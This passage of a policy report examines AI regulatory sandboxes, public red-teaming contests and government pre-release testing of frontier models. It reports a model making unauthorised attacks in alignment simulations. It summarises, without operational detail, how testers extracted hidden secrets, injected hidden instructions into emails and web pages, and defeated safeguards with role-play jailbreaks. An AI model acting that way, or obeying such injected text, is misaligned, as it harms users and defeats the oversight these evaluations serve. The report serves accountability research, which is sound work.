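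A related sandbox began on 23 November 2026, when the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, invited developers of mental health products to apply. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Medical device law may cover only some of these products. The sandbox will examine how to evaluate them, and it had no results by early December.

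### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

Utah has no fixed application round. A company emails the state's AI office describing its product, the intended users and the rule that stands in its way, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that the first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. The office does not appear to have published how many companies it has turned down.

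Its best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system has renewed prescriptions since January 2026. Patients with chronic conditions can get another 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, without visiting a doctor. The programme covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

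The state hopes to relieve clinics of routine paperwork and help patients stay on their medicines. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Slow renewals can account for only some of those deaths, since side effects, cost and forgetfulness also keep people from taking their medicines.

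The main danger is that a medicine that was safe at the last appointment may no longer be safe. A patient taking a blood pressure drug might since have developed kidney disease, or another doctor might have prescribed a drug that interacts with it. The AI system could miss either change if the patient does not mention it and the system has no access to the medical record.

At the launch of the programme, Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic's system had matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which patients described a new complaint. Renewing a long-term medicine is a different task, and the hard part is noticing the few patients who should not get a renewal.

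The pilot had a better safeguard. Politico reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handled that class alone. This review would probably catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance that the first 250 included no dangerous case would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. Checking a sample of later renewals would therefore matter more than reviewing the first 250.

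In May 2026, Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* reported that initial results suggested the Doctronic programme was working. However, there appear to be no published counts of wrong renewals, refused requests or harmed patients. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Doctronic is safer than an overworked clinic.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the state's AI prescription pilot. Board members felt blindsided by the pilot, according to Medical Economics. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), thanking the board for its expertise and addressing its objections. By July the board wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

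In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. It weighed the benefits of access against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable because a doctor may also approve a renewal without the full record, but it would be more persuasive with data on how often each kind of renewal goes wrong.

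The pilot continued. By October, the state's experiment also included projects by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Utah does well on disclosure, which is one part of accountability. Anyone can read the agreement with Doctronic, the officials' reply to the medical board and the memorandum on health records. The board was a forum in Bovens's sense, since it had the expertise to question the pilot and got an answer within a day. But the pilot continued even though most of the board's members objected. The MHRA, by contrast, has published detailed results from trials that did not affect anyone's treatment.

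### Spain, the data protection authorities and industry testing

Spain's sandbox has not matched either level of disclosure. The Spanish AI agency published its compliance guidelines in December 2025, according to Marcelin. Developers outside the sandbox can use them, so the trials have had some wider benefit. But no account of how the 12 high-risk systems performed seems to be public, and readers cannot tell which advice in the guidelines came from a failure in the trials and which from an official's reading of the AI Act.

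Data protection authorities have run AI sandboxes for longer, but they mostly answer legal questions about personal data and seldom measure a product's accuracy. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, chose four of 25 applicants for its first round in 2021, looking for projects that would benefit individuals or society. One was NAV, the state welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away from work so that its staff could avoid unnecessary meetings.

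Datatilsynet concluded in its exit report that NAV could use such a tool to support its decisions, but that the law might not allow it to train the model on the records of past claimants. Datatilsynet published this unwelcome finding and named the public body involved, so a citizen or a member of parliament could ask NAV what it planned to do, or ask the government to change the law. Few other sandbox reports give the public such a clear basis for questions.

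Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepted 10 of 64 applicants to the first round of its sandbox in 2019. It publishes exit reports on named participants. One of them, Onfido, wanted to reduce racial bias in its software, which checks people's identity by comparing a photograph of their face with an identity document. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, devoted its 2023 round to AI in public services. It advised participants including the national employment agency and the Paris transport operator, but did not exempt them from any rules.

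The FCA's AI Live Testing is for financial firms that are almost ready to use an AI system with customers. In December 2025, the FCA named the first participants, which included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. Their uses of AI included handling complaints and helping people manage their money. The announcement came too early to include results.

For Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pilot did not need a regulator to supervise each trial. Across the published case studies, standard benchmarks rarely fitted the product, so testers had to create their own data for each use. They also needed people to check the language models they used as judges. TORTUS had the same two problems in a different country.

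| Programme | Places | What participants tested | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock, pilot | 5 of about 40 applicants; 4 finished | Medical AI and gaps in device rules | Programme report with the firms' results |
| AI Airlock, second phase | 7 of 51 applicants; 3 tested products | Medical AI and gaps in device rules | Case reports, workshop reports and programme report |
| Spain | 12 systems | High-risk AI, against the AI Act | Compliance guidelines; apparently no results for each system |
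| Norway, first round | 4 of 25 applicants | Mainly the lawful use of personal data | Exit reports on named projects |
| ICO, first round | 10 of 64 applicants | Mainly the lawful use of personal data | Exit reports on named projects |
| CNIL, 2023 round | A small group of public services | Mainly the lawful use of personal data | General recommendations |
| FCA AI Live Testing, first group | A small group of named firms | AI close to release to customers | Firms' names and types of use at launch |
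| Singapore's assurance pilot | 17 organisations and 16 testers | Generative AI already in use or close to it | Case studies and general lessons |
| Utah | Individual agreements | Products that state rules would hinder | Agreement, officials' letter and memorandum for Doctronic; apparently no error rates |

### How much a participant's own report can prove

Nearly all the measurements above come from companies that tested their own products, but they are still useful. TORTUS admitted that one of its two safety mechanisms had made no significant difference in real use, and that 39% of its real notes contained drift with both mechanisms off. A company has little reason to invent such findings, so they are probably the most reliable in its report. They also show that drift occurs, so other makers of note-taking software now have to explain why their products would be free of it.

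The comparison between having the Shell on and off is also fairly strong. TORTUS ran the same consultations both ways, so differences between patients or clinicians cannot explain the result. But the Shell was already in use before the company joined the Airlock, so the trial measured how well the Shell works, not whether the sandbox made the product safer.

A participant's report is much weaker evidence about the rest of the market. Developers chose to apply, and the MHRA favoured those that had their own data and were ready to test. A company with poor records and no safety staff would probably not have got in, and its notes might be much worse. The results also depend on the participant's choices, such as which errors to count and how to define them.

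An independent body could remove some of this doubt by repeating part of each trial. The MHRA already argues that, for AI that reads tissue samples, data for a regulatory benchmark must be independent of the manufacturer's development work. TORTUS's real consultations would be harder to check because the company deletes them, but a regulator could run the software on simulated consultations that the company had never seen. This would take little work compared with five months of testing.

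### What firms wanted and officials lacked

The MHRA commissioned outside evaluations of both Airlock phases. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Professor Carl Macrae held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, including the candidates and the regulator's staff. The candidates most wanted direct access to the regulator. One complained that official guidance usually just paraphrases the law, and was glad that in the Airlock "we can actually venture into the grey". According to the MHRA, others valued the sandbox because it made them do safety work they would otherwise have put off.

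The firms also gained a higher public profile and more legitimacy. This somewhat supports the suspicion that firms use a sandbox as a seal of approval, though it does not show that any of them misled customers. The evaluators saw a tension between giving firms constructive help and staying critical of them. One participant thought the Airlock team and its advisory committee acted as a "firewall" between the companies and the people who would later regulate them.

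The MHRA's summaries of the two evaluations do not cover what firms were afraid to disclose, presumably trade secrets or faults. The interviews as published also do not show how much firms held back. Members of the pilot's governing board and advisory committee signed confidentiality agreements, which the MHRA believes reassured the candidates.

For the second phase, the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were highly satisfied with the programme but frustrated by how little guidance it had produced. Technical experts thought testing needed six to 12 months. Participants also wanted more AI specialists in the programme and a larger role for patients and clinicians. Most of these requests came from people who liked the Airlock, which makes the complaint about guidance harder to dismiss.

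In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) drew on their work with companies and regulators to design a shared tool for EU sandboxes. They found that authorities have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. Developers understand their systems but struggle to choose a test, run it and connect the result to a legal requirement. Specialist testers can do this, but they have to assemble the tests and combine the results by hand for each product.

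A regulator without technical staff may not know what a test score means. Landa-Oregi and colleagues give the example of software that detects objects with 99% accuracy, which may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for a car that must avoid pedestrians. Their tool offers a catalogue of tests linked to legal requirements, a dashboard that shows the results to the different parties, and a standard report format. The team is based mainly at a Luxembourg research institute that sells or provides AI assessments, so it has an interest in finding a need for such a tool. It has left a full evaluation of the tool for later.

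The tool could make it easier to compare results across sandboxes if authorities release the reports. Its designers intended it for developers, technical experts and regulators. They did not include patients, tenants and job applicants, who often know things about a product's failures that the intended users would not think to test.

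## Public red-teaming exercises and their results

Public red-teaming exercises include some of the people whom AI sandboxes usually leave out. Since 2023, students, linguists and sociologists have joined security professionals in attacking AI systems at events that governments organised or backed. They have found thousands of faults, but that count is easy to misread because it depends on who the testers were, what earned them points and who judged the results.

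### DEF CON 31

Later organisers copied an event held in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), published on the White House website, presented it as the first public event of its kind. Humane Intelligence organised it with SeedAI and AI Village. Eight companies supplied language models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Those models are long out of date, so the event now matters mainly for its method.

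Contestants did not have to qualify for the Defcon contest. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened, and SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 states. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic error, invent a place, or give false information about citizens' rights. The organisers linked each task to a principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document.

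Testers who believed that a model had failed in the required way submitted the conversation to a judge, who accepted or rejected it as a finding. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations by 2,244 people, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted findings. There were seven judges, an average of about 900 submissions each. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, and each of the top three won a graphics card worth $4,500.

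Testers held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 275 about citizens' rights and 191 about whether a model treated minority groups inconsistently. Heidari warned about this kind of drift. A small number of findings about voting rights, for example, could mean either that the models were reliable or that few people tested them on the subject.

The organisers published their analysis in 2024. Chatbots were hard to push into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Ordinary users could also accidentally steer a model towards a wrong answer by mentioning their own preferences, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). When users sent aggressive messages, models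 mostly matched their tone without making it more extreme, and a few calmed the exchange.

### Why accepted findings do not give a failure rate

It is tempting to turn these counts into a failure rate, but DEF CON's figures produce three different rates.

| 2,702 accepted findings as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| 6,384 submissions | 42.3% |
| 17,469 conversations | 15.5% |
| 164,208 messages, including the models' replies | 1.6% |

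The judges agreed with the testers 42.3% of the time. (The organisers' slides give 45.39%, perhaps because some submissions went ungraded.) The 15.5% is the share of conversations, held by people trying to cause a fault, that ended in an accepted finding. Neither figure measures how often the models failed people who were using them normally.

Suppose that a share *q* of ordinary conversations resemble those at DEF CON, and that these fail at a rate *a*. All other conversations fail at a rate *b*. The failure rate in ordinary use is then:

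*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

The DEF CON results give an estimated failure rate of 15.5% for conversations like those held there, but they don't show how many ordinary conversations are similar or how often the rest fail. They are therefore equally compatible with very different overall failure rates. If one ordinary conversation in 1,000 resembles those at DEF CON and the rest fail one time in 10,000, about one conversation in 3,900 goes wrong. If one in ten resembles them and the rest fail one time in 50, about one in 30 goes wrong.

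Even 15.5% is only a rough estimate of *a*. Testers could run out of time or overlook a fault, such as a false statement that they believed. The figure is also an average over quite different products, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied a model with extra safety filters.

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate success for the same kinds of attack under the same conditions, and if the judge accurately applies the intended definition of harm. Many published comparisons fail one of these requirements. The researchers liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year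 survival on the old one.

The organisers of the 2024 event at DEF CON changed what counted as a finding. They gave 495 participants an open language model called OLMo and deliberately overstated documentation for it. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), participants submitted 200 "flaw reports", each describing behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A flaw report takes more work than recording a single bad answer, but it is more useful for accountability because it compares a product's behaviour with a claim made for it.

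### NIST's pilot and its ordinary users

NIST responded to the lack of information about ordinary use by observing it. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the autumn 2024 pilot of its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications were tested at three levels. In model testing, NIST put a fixed list of questions to each application. In red teaming, which took place through the public online contest that 457 people joined, participants tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications as they normally would.

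The three tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. A film and television guide that gives away an ending represents a system that leaks private information. A meal planner that ignores an allergy represents failures of personalisation, including harmful bias, and a travel adviser that invents a route represents confident falsehood. An application broke its rules if it gave out forbidden content or withheld permitted content. If withholding did not count, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score.

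NIST did not treat the testers' verdicts as final and had trained annotators read 508 dialogues. In the tables that NIST (2025) published, annotators judged that an application had broken a rule in 185 cases and had not in 445, and they could not tell in another 111. A separate set of calibrated judgements has 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations therefore make up 29% of the definite judgements in the first set and 18% in the second. The two sets may cover different dialogues, but the many undecided cases show that the judging was difficult, even when the question was whether a chatbot had spoiled a television series.

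NIST combined the annotators' labels with testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

An application's worst score sometimes came from ordinary users or fixed questions rather than from attackers. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, mainly because those users rated it poorly. Annotators scored it almost the same in red teaming (3.75) and ordinary use (3.58). The meal planner did worst on the fixed questions, which a customer with a nut allergy might well ask. When scored only on broken rules, all three applications did worse in red teaming than in ordinary use. Red teams are therefore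 good at finding broken rules but can miss what annoys or misleads users.

These scores are rough because they come from a pilot and the three levels did not use exactly the same questions. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method, explains that it presents three different models on three different tasks to prevent ranking, since the scores do not yet account for measurement error. NIST also identified the applications only as A, B and C. This was consistent with its *ARIA Program Overview*, which says ARIA is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification. The main follow-up so far is NIST's planning manual for this type of evaluation, published in September 2026.

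### The unpublished CAMLIS report

The highest scorers in the online contest won places at a second exercise, held in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October 2024 as part of the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, one tester, a humanities scholar, recalls attacking chatbots, a system that answers questions from documents, and another that generates video avatars. The tester also talked with staff from NIST, the White House and the federal cybersecurity agency.

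The testers worked in two teams. They tried to make each system fail in six risk categories taken from NIST's guide to generative AI, and they assessed whether those categories were useful for red-teaming.

The results are known mainly from press reports. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, summarising a WIRED investigation, reports that participants found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. The failures included disclosing personal data, helping with cyberattacks and giving information about joining terrorist groups. Participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. The organisers completed a report, but it was never published.

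The Decoder names the four systems as Meta's Llama, a language model; Anote, a platform for building AI models; Synthesia's avatar generator; and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Company representatives attended, so the developers could learn about the faults and repair them, an opportunity their customers did not have.

Kennedy and colleagues, who include some of the organisers, confirm in a published paper that the exercise took place and describe its aims and how they chose the testers. They refer to scientifically significant results but do not say how many findings there were or name their US government partner. The Decoder identifies the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme. The figure of 139 findings and the claim that a finished report exists also come from the press. Without the report, outsiders cannot check how the testers counted findings, for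 instance whether they counted the same trick in two languages once or twice.

Only unnamed sources have explained why the report was withheld. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the decision was probably made before the January 2025 inauguration, while Biden's officials were still in charge. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar work had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

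Two later events complicate the political explanation. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the kind of red teaming done at CAMLIS, while telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. In November 2025, NIST published the report on the ARIA pilot, so the new administration was evidently willing to release some results from this programme. But the pilot tested unnamed products on recipes and television plots, whereas the CAMLIS teams had tested products from identifiable companies for disinformation and other politically sensitive risks. Political caution or a wish to protect the companies could explain the different treatment, but no public document shows which it was.

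### Singapore's published results

Singapore published long reports on both of its exercises. Humane Intelligence also helped to run the 2024 challenge, for which partner institutes in nine Asia-Pacific countries helped choose 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts met in Singapore in November, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. The four models tested were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model built for South-East Asian languages. Testers saw only code names, so that a company's reputation would not influence them.

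IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains the rules of the challenge. Testers had to write as ordinary users would, without hacking techniques, and had up to three prompts for each attempt. They flagged any answer they considered culturally biased and explained why. Annotators who knew the language then accepted or rejected each finding. An accepted finding earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three, with bonuses for variety.

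| Part of the challenge | Flagged answers | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

Gender bias was the largest category of findings from the in-person round, at 26.1%. Some of the bias reflected local stereotypes that an English-language test would miss, such as assumptions about people from a particular Indian state or Chinese city.

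IMDA regards the higher figure for regional languages as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, though it warns that the testers' fluency affected the result. Part of the gap could also come from stricter marking in English, because IMDA's own staff graded the English answers while each country's annotator graded those in its language.

The percentages also need careful reading. IMDA's table shows that testers flagged 207 answers to English prompts about race, religion or ethnicity, and that 55.6% of these were accepted. At one point IMDA describes this figure as the share of all such prompts that led to a biased answer, but it excludes every prompt that got an unobjectionable reply. Single prompts produced 86.1% of the in-person findings, but the rules gave the most points for single-prompt findings.

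IMDA acknowledges other weaknesses. Some testers forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever came first. Annotators struggled to sort borderline answers into "harmful" and "not harmful", and several considered whether a sliding scale would have worked better. Different testers also put different questions to each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the four models. The more than 3,000 accepted examples are still ample evidence for the main finding, that models produce cultural stereotypes in response to everyday requests, although they do not show how common the problem is.

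In January 2026, IMDA held a second challenge, on leaks of confidential data. Partner institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 testers, who had three hours to attack seven simulated applications, half the time in English and half in a regional language. IMDA hid a secret phrase in each application, and testers scored by extracting it and entering it on the platform (IMDA, 2026). This left little room for dispute over judging, because an entry either matched the phrase or did not. But the method only works for faults with such a clear answer, so the exercise could not cover cultural bias, the subject of the first challenge.

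Every tester extracted at least one secret in each language, but only six solved all the tasks in both. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types, three of which succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. For one of these, the success rate was 53% in regional languages and 22% in English. For the other two, the gaps were about 11 points and 1 point. The fourth type succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26% against 38%. The same prompt could extract the secret on one attempt and fail on the next, so a developer who sees no leak in one test should test again.

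### Contests for attacking AI agents

The largest recent exercises have tested AI agents. In a spring 2025 contest backed by the UK AISI, testers made 1.8 million attempts to cause 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). The models stayed anonymous during the event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also sponsors, and that the $171,800 in prizes rewarded both the number of successes and speed.

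A later Gray Swan contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times.

The similar success rates in the two contests, 3.4% and 3.2%, do not show that agents were equally safe in both. The contests had different models, targets and kinds of attack, so they fail Chouldechova and colleagues' test for a fair comparison.

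CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every one of the 13 models failed at least once. Each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average, so even a fairly robust model would be expected to fail. A model that failed only once in 5,000 attempts, for example, would still have a 98% chance of at least one failure. A real attacker may need only one success, so the finding is a fair warning to anyone who gives an agent access to their email, but it does not help a customer choose between agents.

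The differences between models are more useful for that purpose. CAISI found that some models failed far more often than others and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but attacks seldom transferred in the other direction. The transfer result comes from trying the same attacks on different models after the contest, so it is a much fairer comparison than the raw success rates.

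### Whether developers had to answer

Members of the public can question a developer about a finding only if they know whose product failed. The exercises differ widely in whether they disclose this.

| Exercise | Findings | Whether outsiders can tell whose system failed |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,702 accepted | No; the data has no company labels |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 200 flaw reports | Yes; there was only one model |
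| ARIA pilot, 2024 | 508 annotated dialogues | No; letters replace the names |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | 139, according to the press | Only from press reports |
| Singapore, 2024 | 3,222 accepted | The four models have names but no ranking |
| Singapore, 2026 | Success rates by language and attack type | The two underlying models have names; the applications were simulated |
| Indirect prompt injection contest | 8,648 successful attacks | Yes; success rates for each model |

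Organisers have a practical reason to withhold company names, because participation is voluntary and the eight competitors might not have brought their models to DEF CON if they had expected to be ranked publicly. The companies also had some influence over the result. The partners received the DEF CON report for review before publication, and its authors included employees of Cohere and Google, though according to OODA Loop the authors described their analysis as independent.

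The indirect prompt injection contest suggests that this worry about names is exaggerated, at least for the largest developers. Several frontier laboratories helped publish a paper that gives a success rate for each model. The researchers also plan quarterly updates, which would let outsiders see whether a developer improves. They were more cautious about the attacks, releasing 95 that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, but on none of the closed models in the contest. This protects users of the closed models from copycats, but it also makes Qwen's failures easier for independent researchers to check than those of its American competitors.

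Customers and journalists can use a published failure rate to question a company, and the rate may damage the company's reputation, which Bovens would count as a consequence. But no developer appears to have had to explain a finding from any of these exercises to a parliament, regulator or court. The organisers had no power to demand an explanation, and the government bodies involved did not take on that role. CAISI will use the contest data to improve its measurements, and IMDA plans to turn its first challenge's findings into an automated test for cultural bias. IMDA also recommends that developers check their training data, test continuously and tell users which languages a model handles badly, but it cannot tell from the recommendations alone whether anyone has followed them.

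### What the public gets from taking part

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examined public red-teaming exercises from the participants' side. The study, by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three such exercises. Its main criticism is that the public tests systems only after companies have built them. By then the developer has chosen the training data, the purpose of the product and often the release date.

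Singh and colleagues also think that AI red teaming has become too narrow. Military and security red teams examine an organisation's plans and routines as well as its technology, because accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* arose from normal working practices. AI red teaming mostly consists of typing prompts into a finished model. People who had done red teaming in other fields often said this ignores what those fields have learned. In the repair-queue example, testers could discover through prompts that the software misjudges reports in poor English, but not why the firm never tested for this or why landlords used the software for a year without noticing.

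Singh and colleagues ask whether these events protect the public or use it as a resource. DEF CON 31 gives some grounds for the question, since more than 2,000 people produced a dataset that companies can use to test their models, and three of them received a graphics card. But participants may also have learned something. Singh and colleagues see public education as a real benefit of the events, because people learn how AI systems fail and how to use them more carefully. Interviews with people who organise or join red teams cannot show how long this learning lasts or whether it reaches people who did not attend.

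Singapore's first challenge partly answered the criticism. Before testing began, experts from each country discussed which biases mattered most there and voted on the priorities. The Indian group added caste, which was missing from the American list IMDA started from, and the South Korean group made physical appearance one of its three priorities. Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. The experts thus helped decide what would count as a failure, whereas the contestants at DEF CON were given a fixed board of 21 tasks. However, they were specialists selected by institutes, and they had no say in how the four companies had trained their models.

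## Government tests of frontier models before release

Government specialists can test an unreleased version of a model, sometimes without its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests). Participants in public exercises get only the version that the developer is willing to show them. The UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have each carried out dozens of evaluations. They learn things that volunteers could not, but developers and other officials hear far more about the results than the public does.

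### From agreement to release

CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five major laboratories, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover joint research and tests both before and after release. The two older agreements had been renegotiated to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

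The UK AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as the American deals. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. In its first year the UK AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks, so it could have missed a weaker model with poor safeguards.

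Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. If a model with full safeguards refuses to write attack code, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or is following its training, and a criminal who gets round that training could use any skill it has. Testers also need the version that customers will get, to find out how hard it is to misuse.

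Neither institute seems to have published a minimum testing period. The nearest thing to a public standard is Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for up to 30 days of access, but only to models above a classified threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The May agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials who know how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks can build a test from that knowledge without revealing it. This is probably the best argument for having a state body do the testing, but nobody outside can check whether the test was hard enough. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out at the time that CAISI's testing standards remained unclear, so outsiders do not know what a model had to do when CAISI tested it.

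After the test, the institute tells the developer what it found. In the United States, specialists from other agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The developer may fix any faults and may describe them in its system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The developer then decides whether to release the model. Nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

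### What the testers measure

The cheapest method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. This works for testing scientific knowledge, but a model that can answer questions about a task may be unable to do it. Testers therefore also give AI agents practical tasks in a test environment and read the records of what the agents did. The table below draws on the UK AISI's publications.

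| Subject | How testers examine it | A published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Short tasks at four levels of difficulty; simulated networks for an agent to break into | GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the simulated attacks from start to end |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Knowledge tests; studies of whether models help novices with lab work | By 2025, models outscored PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests |
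| Autonomy | Long tasks without human help, including tests of whether a model could copy itself | By 2025, models finished hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time |
| Strength of safeguards | Specialists look for ways round a model's rules | By late 2025, testers had found a way round the rules of every system |
| Alignment (whether a model acts as its users intend) | Simulated situations in which a model could misbehave | GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |

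Capability tests measure whether a model can do something when told to, while alignment tests measure whether it misbehaves when given the opportunity. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes alignment testing as still at an early stage. The study covered three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of them in a pre-release version.

What the tests cover is still changing. In July 2026 the UK AISI described tests of the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models internally. These matter because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of chemistry test questions and the first to come from its partnership with CAISSI (formerly CAISI). DualChem should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemical work, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark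 through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Outsiders can examine some of the methods even when the results stay private. The UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and has since added tools for analysing agents' records. A university group can use these to test a released model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to repeat a test on a version without safeguards.

### The joint reports of late 2024

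The two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. Both models are obsolete, but the reports still matter because each covered several kinds of risk in a single named product and compared it with other models.

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that Claude, when given software for biological research, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. In most cases, testers defeated its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as simply asking it to play a character who ignores all restrictions.

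The o1 results were less alarming. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* says they showed cyber risks similar to Claude's and reliability problems that Claude did not have. o1 did worse than OpenAI's older GPT-4o in general reasoning and coding, and about equally well in biological research. This is surprising because OpenAI marketed o1 for its reasoning. The trouble o1 had with the testers' tools may explain part of the result, in which case the test understated what o1 could do with a better setup.

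A buyer could have used these reports to compare two products, and a journalist could have asked Anthropic what it had done about the jailbreaks. Neither institute appears to have published as broad a report on a single model since.

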